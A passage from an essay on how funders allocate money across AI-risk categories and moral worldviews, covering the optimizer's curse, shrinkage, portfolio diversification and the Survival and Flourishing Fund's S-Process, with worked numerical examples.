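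Averaging doesn't settle the remaining comparisons, because the ranking depends on which catastrophe the funder counts as 1. If every other catastrophe counts as 1, a coup counts as 1/4 under one moral view and 4 under the other, for an average of 2.125. Coup safeguards are then worth 4 × 2.125 = 8.5 and beat DNA screening at 5. If a coup counts as 1 instead, every other catastrophe counts as 4 or 1/4, which also averages 2.125. DNA screening is then worth 5 × 2.125 = 10.6 and beats coup safeguards at 4. The facts, the moral views and the credences are the same in both calculations. Open Philanthropy described this problem in 2018 for comparisons between chickens and people.

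The funder could try to avoid choosing a unit by dividing each view's scores by that view's highest score, but the ranking can then depend on which other interventions are on the list. With weight security on the list, DNA screening averages 0.564 across the two views and coup safeguards 0.554. If another donor pays for all of the weight security, it comes off the list, the highest score on the liberty view drops from 17 to 16, and coup safeguards lead by 0.583 to 0.573. The funder would then switch its last grant to coup safeguards because an unrelated project left the list.

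### Fixed budgets and missed trades

A funder could avoid choosing an average by giving each worldview a fixed budget. Sempere's *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* shows that this can make the funder's grants inconsistent, which is a problem even for people who think values can't be compared. Sempere imagines a funder that gives each cause a fixed sum every year. The grants it makes and rejects imply how much of one kind of good it would give up for another. In the first year, they imply that a unit of good in one cause is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units in the other. The next year, the opportunities change but the budgets don't, and the grants imply a range that contradicts the first.

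Suppose a funder gives alignment research and coup safeguards $20 million each every year. In the first year, the alignment proposals are unusually good, and in the second, the coup proposals are. This is what would happen if the funder moved $10 million to the better proposals each year:

| | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reduction in takeover risk | 60 | −20 | 40 |
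| Extra reduction in coup risk | −20 | 60 | 40 |

A funder that keeps its budgets fixed rejects both moves. In the first year, it acts as if one unit of coup risk were worth at least three units of takeover risk, and in the second, as if it were worth at most a third of a unit. If the funder made both moves, a person who cares only about takeovers and a person who cares only about coups would each get 40 more units of the risk reduction they want. Neither has to judge how bad a coup is compared with a takeover, so incommensurable values don't justify fixed budgets.

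The best reply is to keep the budgets and let their managers trade. The manager for coup safeguards lends $10 million in the first year and gets it back in the second. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* develops a theory that covers both trade between moral theories and contracts about the future. Open Philanthropy also departed from the simplest version of diversification. In a passage Sempere quotes, it was willing to give up a modest, ordinary amount of good by one worldview's standards for a huge and unusual amount by another's.

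Sempere agrees that trading would probably remove the flaw but calls such solutions hacks, because the terms would depend on each side's negotiating skill or stubbornness, and suspects that a funder would do better to ask itself how much it values each outcome. The complaint about how the gains get divided is fair, but that problem is less worrying than the original flaw. In the example, any exchange rate between 1/3 and 3 units of takeover risk for one unit of coup risk would lead the funder to make both moves. If the managers agreed on one such rate and kept to it, the funder would again have a single ranking, although the rate would come from negotiation when it should come from a moral judgment.

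Managers also have reason to talk to each other about cross-cutting interventions. Suppose the survival view and the liberty view each get a manager with $45 million. Both managers value weight security, so each would gain if the other paid for it. If each waits for the other to pay, their money goes to alignment research, DNA screening and coup safeguards, the same three grants that separate budgets for misalignment, misuse and power concentration produced. Each manager would have preferred to fund weight security without the other's help. Worldview budgets can therefore neglect a cross-cutting intervention for much the same reason that category budgets do.

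Trading has practical limits. The lender takes a risk because nobody knows in the first year how good the second year's proposals will be. The managers also need estimates good enough to tell 60 units from 20. Sempere considers estimation fairly advanced in global health but very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, and thinks a large foundation could improve it for less than $10 million. For AI risk, some of the missed trades may be impossible to identify no matter how much a foundation spends.

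### The Cross-Cause Fund

The most explicit attempt to serve several worldviews with one calculation is the Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026. It pools donations and passes them on to other funds, eight at launch, that work on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes how the model divides the money:

1. Estimate what each fund achieves in its own units, such as years of human life or years of chicken suffering averted, by running thousands or millions of simulations.
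2. Define several worldviews and assign a credence to each. They differ over the moral weight of animals, the weight of distant effects and the right attitude to risk, among other things.
3. Score every fund under every worldview.
4. Combine the scores and hand out the budget in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score each time it receives money.

In the last step, six methods each divide an assumed $200 million. Rethink Priorities is unsure which method is best, so it gives each one a credence too, and the final allocation is the average of the six results, weighted by those credences.

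Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows the scoring with an earlier version of the data. For one kind of effect, the formula is:

score = moral weight × Σ (effect in each period × weight of that period)

One worldview in the walkthrough gives full weight to the next five years, less to each later period, and a weight of 0.1 to everything after 500 years. Under it, GiveWell's fund scores about 20,000, of which about 12,900 comes from lives saved and the rest from effects on disability and income. The biosecurity fund Sentinel Bio scores about 10³¹, because preventing extinction would also save all future generations. The scores are very different under a worldview that discounts the most optimistic outcomes. It counts simulated results in full up to the 97.5th percentile, gives rapidly less weight to anything higher, and ignores the top 0.1%.

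| Fund | Score if neutral about risk | Score if sceptical of high outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

If we exclude the best few per cent of outcomes, all three catastrophic-risk funds appear to do harm, and the AI fund appears to do the most. No single ranking could satisfy both worldviews, so the method of combining the worldviews matters a great deal.

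### Ways to combine worldviews

Suppose a donor with $10 million has 80% credence in the sceptical worldview and 20% in the neutral one. If each worldview controls a share of the money equal to its credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio $2 million. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call this kind of split intuitively attractive and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly this way.

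The donor could instead *maximize expected choiceworthiness*, which means averaging each fund's scores across worldviews, weighted by credence, and funding the one with the highest average. This produces a single ranking, but the worldview with the largest scores determines it almost regardless of the donor's credence in that worldview. Sentinel Bio's average is 0.2 × 1.12 × 10³¹ − 0.8 × 5.18 × 10²⁹, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰, while GiveWell's is about 20,000. Sentinel Bio therefore gets all $10 million, even though the donor is 80% confident in a worldview in which it is harmful.

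Rethink Priorities favours bargaining methods to prevent one extreme view from taking over the budget in this way. *Nash bargaining* chooses the allocation that maximizes the product of the worldviews' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Suppose two worldviews have equal credence and $10 million each. Each has a favourite project that is worth 10 per $1 million by its own standard and nothing by the other's. A third project is worth 8 per $1 million by both standards. With separate budgets, each worldview funds its favourite and gets 100. Under Nash bargaining, all $20 million goes to the shared project and each gets 160.

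Averaging several methods loses some of that gain. If the donor gives half weight to separate budgets and half to Nash bargaining, $5 million goes to each favourite and $10 million to the shared project. Each worldview gets 50 + 80 = 130, which is less than it would get from bargaining alone. Averaging is still understandable for a donor that can't decide which method is right. Rethink Priorities' *we should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* argues that the methods give profoundly different recommendations even when they start from the same beliefs and facts.

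The choice of method can matter more than some of the facts. The May version of the model cut the estimated value of all work outside AI risk by 40%, to allow for AI making that work irrelevant or causing a catastrophe. A Rethink Priorities staff member said this figure came from informally asking several people and from personal judgment. Raising the cut to 90% would not give AI risk much more money, and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, because the cut also applies to biological and nuclear work.

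The ranking also depends heavily on how the total risk of extinction is divided among AI, biological and nuclear causes. Rethink Priorities says it is uncertain about this division and that small changes in it can move significant parts of the allocation. For this reason, its *Cross-Cause Fund* gives lower confidence to the split among the catastrophic-risk funds than to the other splits. As an invented example, suppose AI causes 8 percentage points of extinction risk and engineered diseases cause 3. Each $1 million removes 0.1% of the AI risk or 0.25% of the disease risk. If one risk unit is 0.0001 percentage points, $1 million removes 80 units through the AI fund and 75 through the biosecurity fund. If half a percentage point of risk moves from AI to disease, the total risk stays the same, but the AI fund's figure falls to 75 and the biosecurity fund's rises to 87.5.

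This is a disagreement about facts, so adding worldviews won't resolve it. As in the experiments on car failures, the estimates might also change if misalignment, AI misuse and power concentration were listed separately instead of together as "AI".

The size of the budget matters too. The fund paid out a little over $700,000 in its first round, according to Rethink Priorities' *cross cause fund our first distribution round*, but divided it in the proportions recommended for $200 million, on the reasoning that each gift is part of a much larger pool of donations. This makes sense if other donors supply the rest of the $200 million in the recommended proportions. If they don't, a strict marginal ranking would direct the $700,000 to whatever ranks highest at the start, and most of the diversification that comes from diminishing returns would disappear.

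### Splitting a worldview

Someone also has to decide which worldviews go into the model. A reader of the launch post objected that Rethink Priorities gave 60% of the credence to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, and left out the reader's preferred theory. The list of worldviews could therefore have the same weakness as a list of risk categories.

Suppose a funder has 40% credence in the survival view, 30% in the liberty view, and 30% in a view on which only people alive today matter. A colleague points out that the survival view comes in two versions, which differ only in whether people born more than a million years from now matter. The funder lists them separately, at 20% each. Both versions lead to the same grants. The other two views lead to different projects, and returns don't diminish.

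| How the funder combines the views | Share for the survival view, listed once | Share for its two versions together |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets in proportion to credence | 40% | 40% |
| One equal share per view | 33% | 50% |
| All the money to the most credible view | 100% | 0% |
| Nash bargaining, weighted by credence | 40% | 40% |
| Nash bargaining, equal weights | 33% | 50% |

Giving each worldview an equal share increases a view's total share when it is split into two versions, just as it did for categories of risk. Following the most credible view has the opposite problem, because a view with 40% credence would lose to one with 30% if it were split into two 20% versions. Weighting by credence avoids both problems because the versions' credences add up to that of the original view, just as splitting a scenario leaves total risk unchanged. Splitting also doesn't affect maximizing expected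 choiceworthiness, provided both versions keep the original scores.

Rethink Priorities weights its worldviews by credence. In May it used 14, and the five that gave no value to anything more than 100 years away together held 30% of the credence. Weighting all 14 equally would have raised their share to 36%. The difference is small only because the number of such worldviews happened to be roughly proportional to their credence.

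This protection works only if credences stay fixed when a view is split, and people may not keep them fixed. In the model of judgment from the experiments, an assessor who puts a quarter of the weight on an equal split, and whose actual credence in the survival view is 40%, would report 38% when it is one of three views and 42.5% when it is listed as two of four. Setting the credence for the whole view before dividing it helps here, as it did with misuse.

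Proportional budgets also fail to protect a worldview whose two versions really differ. Suppose the survival view controls $30 million. Half its supporters think a takeover is the main danger and half think it is engineered disease:

| Value per $1 million | Takeover is the main danger | Disease is the main danger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| DNA screening | 2 | 8 | 5 |
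| Weight security | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the funder keeps one budget and averages the two groups' estimates, it spends all $30 million on weight security, which both groups value at 180. If it instead treats the groups as two worldviews and gives each $15 million, one share goes to alignment research and the other to DNA screening, and both groups value the total at 15 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 150.

The two groups have the same values and disagree only about facts, so the funder didn't need to give them separate budgets. This mistake is easy to make because Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities both define worldviews as mixtures of moral and empirical beliefs. A funder that wants to diversify over values can first account for every factual disagreement in its probabilities, then give separate weight only to the moral views that remain. Supporters of separate budgets for misalignment and misuse would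 then have to show that they disagree about values, not only about which risk is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

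## What happens to a ranking when the estimates are wrong?

A funder can account for every factual disagreement in its probabilities and still get some of the numbers wrong. Ranking makes these errors more harmful because the funder spends its money on the interventions with the highest estimates, and those estimates are the most likely to be too high.

### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, works through their simplest example. Three options are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one separately, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the analyst picks the highest of the three, and the highest is 0.85 too high on average. The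 excess grows with the number of options:

| Equally good options | Average excess of the top estimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |

If 30 proposals were each worth 5 risk units per $1 million, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 2, the best-looking proposal would appear to be worth about 9. This is because the highest of 30 such estimates would be too high by about twice the standard deviation, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

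The excess is smaller when some options really are better. In a 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, and the chosen estimate is 0.54 too high on average. When the gap is two standard deviations, the analyst picks the best one 92% of the time, and the average excess is 0.21. The original paper gave the two excesses as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

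The analyst may still have chosen well. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse is over-optimism about the chosen option. If three options are equally good, picking the one with the highest estimate does no harm. If they are one standard deviation apart, picking the highest beats dividing the money equally. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, equal shares give an average of 0. The highest estimate belongs to the best option with probability 0.73, so picking it gives an average of at least 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, even if every wrong pick is the worst option.

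Over-optimism affects decisions that depend on the size of an estimate and not only on its rank. A funder might spend money it should have saved for a better year, or approve a grant that only appears to clear a fixed bar like Coefficient Giving's.

### When some estimates are noisier than others

The order of a ranking becomes unreliable when the errors in the estimates differ in size. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by titotal, simulated a funder choosing among 30 charities. The charities' true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per $1 million, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. The top charity's estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, but the funder picked the best charity slightly more than half the time.

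titotal then made half of the charities "speculative", with errors four times as large and true effects no better on average. Now the funder chose a speculative charity 93% of the time, and usually a well-studied one would have been better. Ignoring the speculative charities altogether saved nearly twice as many lives. Large errors in both directions had spread the speculative estimates out, and the funder saw only the upper end.

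A ranking of AI risk interventions may mislead funders because some estimates are much less reliable than others. A funder may know quite precisely how many DNA orders a screening programme will check but have almost no idea what a new line of alignment research will achieve. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raises a similar concern about comparing AI safety research with cash transfers, and cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on how people can predictably choose the wrong option when the reliability of their estimates varies enough.

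### Shrinkage

The standard correction is *shrinkage*, which moves a noisy estimate towards the average of a class of similar cases:

adjusted estimate = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × class average

The weight *w* depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between the cases:

*w* = 1 ÷ [1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²]

In titotal's simulation, estimates for well-studied charities get a weight of 0.8 and estimates for speculative ones get 0.2. The class average is zero, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for a well-studied charity and 50 for a speculative one. With this correction, the funder chose correctly between the best-looking charity of each kind about 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

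Uncertainty alone doesn't justify giving an estimate a low weight. If the errors in one field are twice as large as in another, but the true values are also twice as spread out, estimates in both fields get the same weight. Someone who thinks the best alignment projects are enormously better than the typical one can therefore accept that estimates of alignment projects are very noisy and still argue against a large discount.

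When every estimate has the same weight and the same class average, shrinkage lowers the high estimates and leaves the order unchanged. The order can change when the weights or the class averages differ. When the class averages differ, an intervention's rank can depend on its label.

When a funder shrinks an uncertain estimate toward the average for similar projects, the ranking can depend on which projects it counts as similar. Suppose a programme of audits for hidden loyalties in AI systems has an estimate of 8, and the funder gives equal weight to that estimate and the group average. The funder could class the audits with other work on power concentration or with other security work at AI companies. If the power-concentration projects average 2, the audits are worth 5 after shrinkage. If the security projects average 6, they are worth 7. DNA screening, with a firm estimate of 6 that needs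 no adjustment, would rank above the audits in the first case and below them in the second.

This is not simply an arithmetical mistake, unlike counting a coup twice. A project of a kind that usually disappoints is more likely to disappoint, but it is wrong to use one class and ignore the other when the audits belong to both.

### Choosing a reference class

One way to combine a narrow class with a wider one is to let the narrow class count for more as its record grows. If the narrow class has *n* past projects, and *k* is the number at which the two classes deserve equal weight, then:

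combined average = [*n* × narrow average + *k* × wide average] ÷ (*n* + *k*)

Suppose the narrow class is hidden-loyalty audits, which average 2, the wide class is all security work at AI companies, which averages 6, and *k* = 12. With four past audits, the combined average is 5, so the estimate of 8 shrinks to 6.5 and the audits rank above DNA screening. With 36 past audits, the combined average is 3, so the estimate shrinks to 5.5 and the audits rank below DNA screening, which means the order still changes, but now because of the evidence from more audits.

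*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that Smith and Winkler's own method also blends two sources, shrinking each estimate towards a mixture of the average the analyst expected beforehand and the average of the estimates received. This helps a funder with little history but many applications. It doesn't help much if the applicants have all exaggerated, because the average of their estimates is then too high as well.

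A funder could also drop named classes and predict each project's value from a fixed list of features, such as the type of evidence, the team's record and the number of steps that have to succeed. Renaming a project then would not change its score. The funder still has to choose the features, and reasonable people could choose differently.

Thrasymachus (2014), in *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally*, warns of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the reference class that suits its view. A person who dislikes a cause can also call its estimates unreliable and discount them heavily. Writing down the classes and weights before seeing any estimates would make both harder.

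A correction can also rely on an average without stating it. Thrasymachus corrects an old estimate that malaria nets bought a year of healthy life for $45, or 2,222 years per $100,000. Multiplying the logarithm of 2,222 (3.347) by a reliability of 0.9 and converting back gives $97 per year. But shrinking a logarithm towards zero assumes that a typical project achieves one unit, here one year per $100,000. Starting instead from years per $1 million gives about $122. Thrasymachus admits that the true average is hard to know, but this calculation assumes one that depends on the choice of unit.

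The weight *w* is easier to check. If two teams independently estimate the same projects and their estimates correlate at 0.5, then *w* is about 0.5. A funder can also record how far its past estimates fell after closer study. For AI risk, closer study rarely reveals how much risk a project removed, so both methods mostly measure whether experts agree.

titotal describes this as something of a trap, because correcting for unreliable estimates requires further estimates that are unreliable too. A funder can also correct twice for the same thing. GiveWell multiplies the apparent benefit of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. titotal thinks that a full correction for the optimizer's curse on top of this would be a mistake, since lucky trial results are one of its causes.

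### Errors that many estimates share

So far the errors have been independent. If one wrong assumption adds the same amount to every estimate, the ranking and the choice stay the same. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each as likely to look too good as too bad. At least one option looks too good 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but 50% of the time if they are always the same. In the second case, the analyst is not disappointed on average.

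Assumptions about AI rarely affect every project equally. If a funder wrongly expects extremely capable AI within three years, it will overrate quick measures such as a security upgrade and underrate slow ones such as training new researchers. Shrinking the estimates for quick projects towards their average would not remove this error, because they all contain it. Two teams that make the same assumption will also agree, which makes their estimates look more reliable than they are.

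Shared errors can also cause the optimizer's curse when funders compare whole fields. Suppose misalignment, misuse and power concentration offer equally good projects, but each field's estimates rely on one assumption that could make all its projects look better or worse than they are. The field with the most favorable assumption will look best, with its projects overestimated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the shared error, and it may then receive the whole budget.

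Category budgets limit this exposure. Suppose a funder has $90 million and five projects that can each use $30 million. Three are alignment projects, worth 9, 8 and 7 risk units per $1 million if methods that work on today's AI systems also work on more advanced ones. If they don't, each alignment project is worth a third as much. The other two projects, DNA screening and coup safeguards, are worth 5 and 4 in either case.

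| Rule | Projects funded | Risk units if the assumption holds | Risk units if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking that takes the assumption for granted | Three alignment projects | 720 | 240 |
| Three equal category budgets | Best alignment project, DNA screening, coup safeguards | 540 | 360 |
| Ranking with at most $60 million on the assumption | Two alignment projects, DNA screening | 660 | 320 |

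Compared with the unadjusted ranking, the category budgets gain 120 units if the assumption fails and lose 180 if it holds, so they do better on average only if failure is more than 60% likely. The spending cap gains 80 units if the assumption fails and loses only 60 if it holds.

A funder that can put a probability on failure needs neither, because it can include that probability in its estimates. The third alignment project then drops below DNA screening if failure is more than about 43% likely, and the second drops below coup safeguards at 75%. Ranking with the adjusted estimates therefore gives the grants in the table's first row if the probability is under 43%, the third row if it is between 43% and 75%, and the second row if it is higher. The case for fixed limits is strongest when nobody has assigned a probability to an error, or nobody trusts the one assigned.

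Even then, category budgets protect a funder only from errors confined to one category. A wrong forecast of when advanced AI will arrive can affect every category. If the managers for misalignment, misuse and power concentration all believe it will arrive soon, all three will fund quick projects, and the whole $90 million will depend on that forecast.

### Equal division among investments

The best-known evidence that a crude split can beat careful optimization comes from finance. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) used seven sets of monthly returns to compare 14 models for choosing a portfolio with the simple rule of putting an equal share into every asset. Each month, they applied the models to the previous 60 or 120 months of data and recorded what the resulting portfolios earned the following month.

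None of the 14 models consistently beat equal shares. A 2006 draft by DeMiguel and colleagues, *1/N*, shows how much of the apparent advantage of optimizing was an illusion. It reports the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's average return above a safe rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. "Optimized" here means the classic method, which uses past averages without any correction for error:

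| Assets | Optimized with hindsight | Optimized with past data only | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the US stock market | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| National stock indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and book value, with four market factors | 0.54 | −0.003 | 0.18 |

Small errors in estimated returns can lead to huge bets. In the draft's example, two assets both return 8% a year, are equally risky and nearly always move together, so the right split is half and half. If an investor overestimates one return at 9%, the model's split becomes 635% in that asset and −535% in the other, which means borrowing and selling the second asset to buy more of the first. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that the classic method would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50.

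The result has held up fairly well. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test with data up to 2023 and again found no method that consistently beat equal shares. But the original methods now had a significantly better Sharpe ratio than equal shares in 19 of 72 comparisons, up from 5 in the first study, and they did even better with longer records. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) finds that moving towards equal shares helps most over short horizons, where the noise is worst.

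AI safety funders have no long record to estimate from, which may strengthen the case for equal shares. But much of the damage in these studies came from negative holdings, and a grant can't be negative. Forbidding negative holdings improved the Sharpe ratios only modestly, but combining that limit with some form of shrinkage worked considerably better. The most successful of the 14 models ignored estimates of average returns and used only the way assets move together. A philanthropic ranking can't do the same, because it needs estimates of average value to rank anything.

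Investors and philanthropists also have different goals, since large swings in results worry an investor much more. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people choosing on behalf of others should reject risk aversion and maximize expected welfare. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues instead that a dislike of risk, or of unknown probabilities, can be a good reason to divide donations. Even on that view, the reason to divide them is the donor's attitude to risk, not the accuracy of the estimates.

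I think the most important difference between shares and grants is that markets tend to remove obvious bargains. If one share is clearly underpriced, investors buy it until it isn't, so an equal split among shares gives up little. No such process equalizes grants, and one may be ten times as good as another. If three options are worth 10, 1 and 1, an equal split averages 4, so a funder would need very bad information for splitting to beat choosing. Equal division also depends on which options are listed, as it did with risk categories. DeMiguel and colleagues treat it as a benchmark and don't recommend it.

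### Alternatives to category budgets

**Spreading money over near-equal options** loses little if the options really are close. If two grants have estimates of 6 and 5.8 risk units per $1 million, splitting $30 million equally gives up 3 risk units out of 180, and the funder learns about both. *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* proposes, as a general rule, giving each option a share equal to its probability of being the best. Options that nobody can tell apart then get roughly equal shares, and an option with a 5% chance of being the best gets 5%.

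The rule can reward uncertainty, though. Suppose one project is certain to produce 5 units of value per $1 million, and another has an expected value of 3 with a standard deviation of 4. The second has about a 31% chance of being better, so it gets about $9.3 million of a $30 million budget. The expected total is then about 19 units lower than the 150 the funder would get by funding only the first project. If the second project had the same expected value but less uncertainty, it would get less money.

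**Spending caps** can limit how much money depends on any one assumption, across all categories. A cap of $60 million on projects that need advanced AI to arrive soon would do this, which the three category budgets failed to do. Setting the size of the cap still takes judgment. Capping each intervention is simpler but brings back an old problem, because an applicant can get twice the limit by splitting a project in two.

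A funder can also cap the influence of any one argument. In a passage on "cluster thinking" quoted in a discussion of *The best cause will disappoint you*, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than if it had implied 10 times. This prevents a single extreme estimate from determining the ranking, but the funder will underrate a cause that really is 1,000 times as good.

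**Sensitivity tests** change one assumption at a time and record which grants change. Rethink Priorities' portfolio-building tool makes this easy. In one example, a funder that maximizes expected value gives everything to reducing existential risk, even with pessimistic assumptions about the projects' chances of success. A small amount of risk aversion moves all the money to global health and animal welfare. Under some of the risk-averse rules, multiplying the assumed cost-effectiveness of existential-risk work by 10 or 100 moves all the money back to that work. Rethink Priorities warns that such recommendations are only as reliable as their inputs, which are highly uncertain.

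The tool treats the risks in different causes as independent, and Rethink Priorities advises caution in using it for charities within one cause, whose outcomes probably aren't independent. A funder comparing several alignment projects that share an assumption would therefore have to change it in all of them at once, because testing each project separately would make the portfolio look safer than it is.

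In the $90 million example, such a test would show that the best alignment project keeps its grant however likely the assumption is to fail. The second project keeps its grant unless the chance of failure is above 75%, and the third keeps its grant only if that chance is below 43%. If the funder's best guess is close to 43%, finding out whether the assumption holds before making the grants would be worth about 51 risk units. DNA screening would need about $10 million to achieve as much, so the funder could reasonably spend several million dollars first on testing today's methods on more advanced systems.

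## What do categories do for a funding organisation?

A funder that wants to test its assumptions about alignment research needs people who understand it, and few of those people could also judge a DNA-screening programme or a plan to prevent coups. Funders therefore have good reason to hire by category. Giving each team its own budget is a separate decision, though hiring this way makes it tempting. Some funders have tried to keep specialists while letting money move between their areas.

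### Specialists, grantees and outsiders

Categories make specialists easier to recruit, because universities and conferences already sort people by field. Specialists know who does good work and can spot mistakes that a generalist would miss. They can also often compare two alignment projects without estimating the probability of an AI takeover.

Categories also save time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the latest grant round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where each evaluator was supposed to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes per application. If five specialists took 40 applications each, they would have 45 minutes per application in the same 30 hours. Mowshowitz, who has been an evaluator there four times, regularly spends more than 30 hours and still thought the process was breaking down, because nobody can keep 200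 applications in mind at once.

Grantees want to know whether their funding will last, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't promise that it will. It changes its evaluators every round, requires past grantees to apply again, and takes six to eight months to complete a round. A group that depends on it can't safely offer a researcher a three-year job. A budget reserved for the group's field would help, although it wouldn't guarantee funding for the group itself.

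A ranking can account for this if it includes what is lost by switching. Suppose a team receives $10 million a year and achieves 5 risk units per $1 million, and a rival team could achieve 5.5. Switching would gain 5 units a year. If closing one team and building up the other would lose the equivalent of 12 units, the funder should switch only if it expects the rival's advantage to last more than 2.4 years.

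Category budgets give outsiders a way to check what a funder does. Nobody can observe how much total risk a grant removed, but if a funder promises $10 million for work on power concentration and spends $4 million, anyone can see the shortfall. Sorting grants into categories afterwards, as an outside analyst did with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants, shows where the money went, but it can't show whether a funder kept its commitments unless the funder made them in advance.

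A separate fund also makes its manager easier to judge. The Long Term Future Fund, which mostly supports work on AI, is spending down its money and plans to give about a quarter of what remains to a new AI fund. According to *Closing the LTFF*, giving the new fund a different name lets its manager, Lowe, build a record and be judged on it.

### The 89% estimate

In 2025 Rethink Priorities estimated how much prioritisation work stays within a single cause. It looked at ten organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It estimated how many full-time staff each organisation devoted to setting priorities, using public staff lists and brief conversations, and sorted their work into three kinds:

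| Kind of work | Full-time staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking interventions within a cause | 198 | 89% |
| Ranking whole causes | 19.5 | 9% |
| Ranking interventions across causes | 4 | 2% |

Rethink Priorities calls the figures rough and the list of organisations incomplete. The count also leaves out individuals who think about priorities informally. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, 45 of the 59 people counted at Coefficient Giving for work within a cause were mainly grantmakers, and the count includes 32 people at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies threats from AI. Leaving out both groups lowers the 89% to about 84%. Leaving out the Global Priorities Institute, which had nearly 16 of the 19.5 people who ranked causes, raises it to about 96%, so the broad result holds in both cases.

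It reveals little about AI funders, though, because the causes were global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. A researcher who compared alignment research with DNA screening would be working within one cause, global catastrophic risks, so an organisation could rank every AI intervention against every other and still count towards the 89%.

The estimate also doesn't show that the balance is wrong. Comparing two malaria programmes may be a better use of an analyst's time than comparing malaria with AI. Rethink Priorities suspects that effective altruists are badly misallocating their effort. But it has an interest in the question, since it employed more than three of the four people who ranked interventions across causes.

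### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund ranks applicants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It asks its evaluators for something close to the marginal values in a ranking. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the method, called the S-Process (short for "Simulation Process"):

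1. Each evaluator gives every applicant a *marginal utility function*, a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received any given amount.
2. The evaluators discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
3. Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators, to show how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
4. An algorithm turns the curves into grants. It simulates the evaluators taking turns, with each one giving a small sum to whichever applicant now has the highest value on that evaluator's curve.
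5. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

In a 2021 round, the sum in the fourth step was $1,000. Evaluators drew each curve by choosing the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how much the curve bent in between. They could also put a value on saving the money for a later round, and that value set a minimum standard for every grant.

Suppose an evaluator has $650,000 for two applicants, and the value of an extra dollar to each falls in a straight line as that applicant's funding grows. For an alignment lab, this value starts at 10 and reaches zero at $1 million. For a screening group, it starts at 8 and reaches zero at $400,000. The algorithm gives the lab $500,000 and the screening group $150,000, at which point another dollar would be worth 5 in either place.

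Suppose the screening group convinces the evaluator that it could use $800,000. Its curve still starts at 8 but falls half as fast, so it gets $225,000 and the lab gets $425,000. Applicants therefore have a reason to ask for a lot of money. An evaluator can correct for this by bending the curve, but only after noticing that the request is inflated.

The algorithm lets one enthusiastic evaluator with enough money fund a project that all the others ignore, which helps proposals that fit no category. In 2025 the Open Memetics Institute received a recommendation of $100,000, all of it from evaluators in one track. Memetics, the study of how ideas spread, would be hard to place under misalignment, misuse or power concentration. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* also lists fertility, longevity and mathematics among the subjects the fund supported that year.

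But relying on enthusiasm makes the optimizer's curse worse. If twelve people estimate a project's value and the most optimistic one can fund it, the project may get money because that person overestimated its value. The fund partly offsets this with a simulated evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which uses the average of everyone's curves and directed about a tenth of the money in 2025.

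Evaluators can think in categories even without category budgets. According to one evaluator's account of the 2021 round, evaluators usually began by asking which cause an application belonged to, and groups with a familiar story about their impact did better. An unusual proposal still needed a reader willing to work out what it was for.

### The 2025 round

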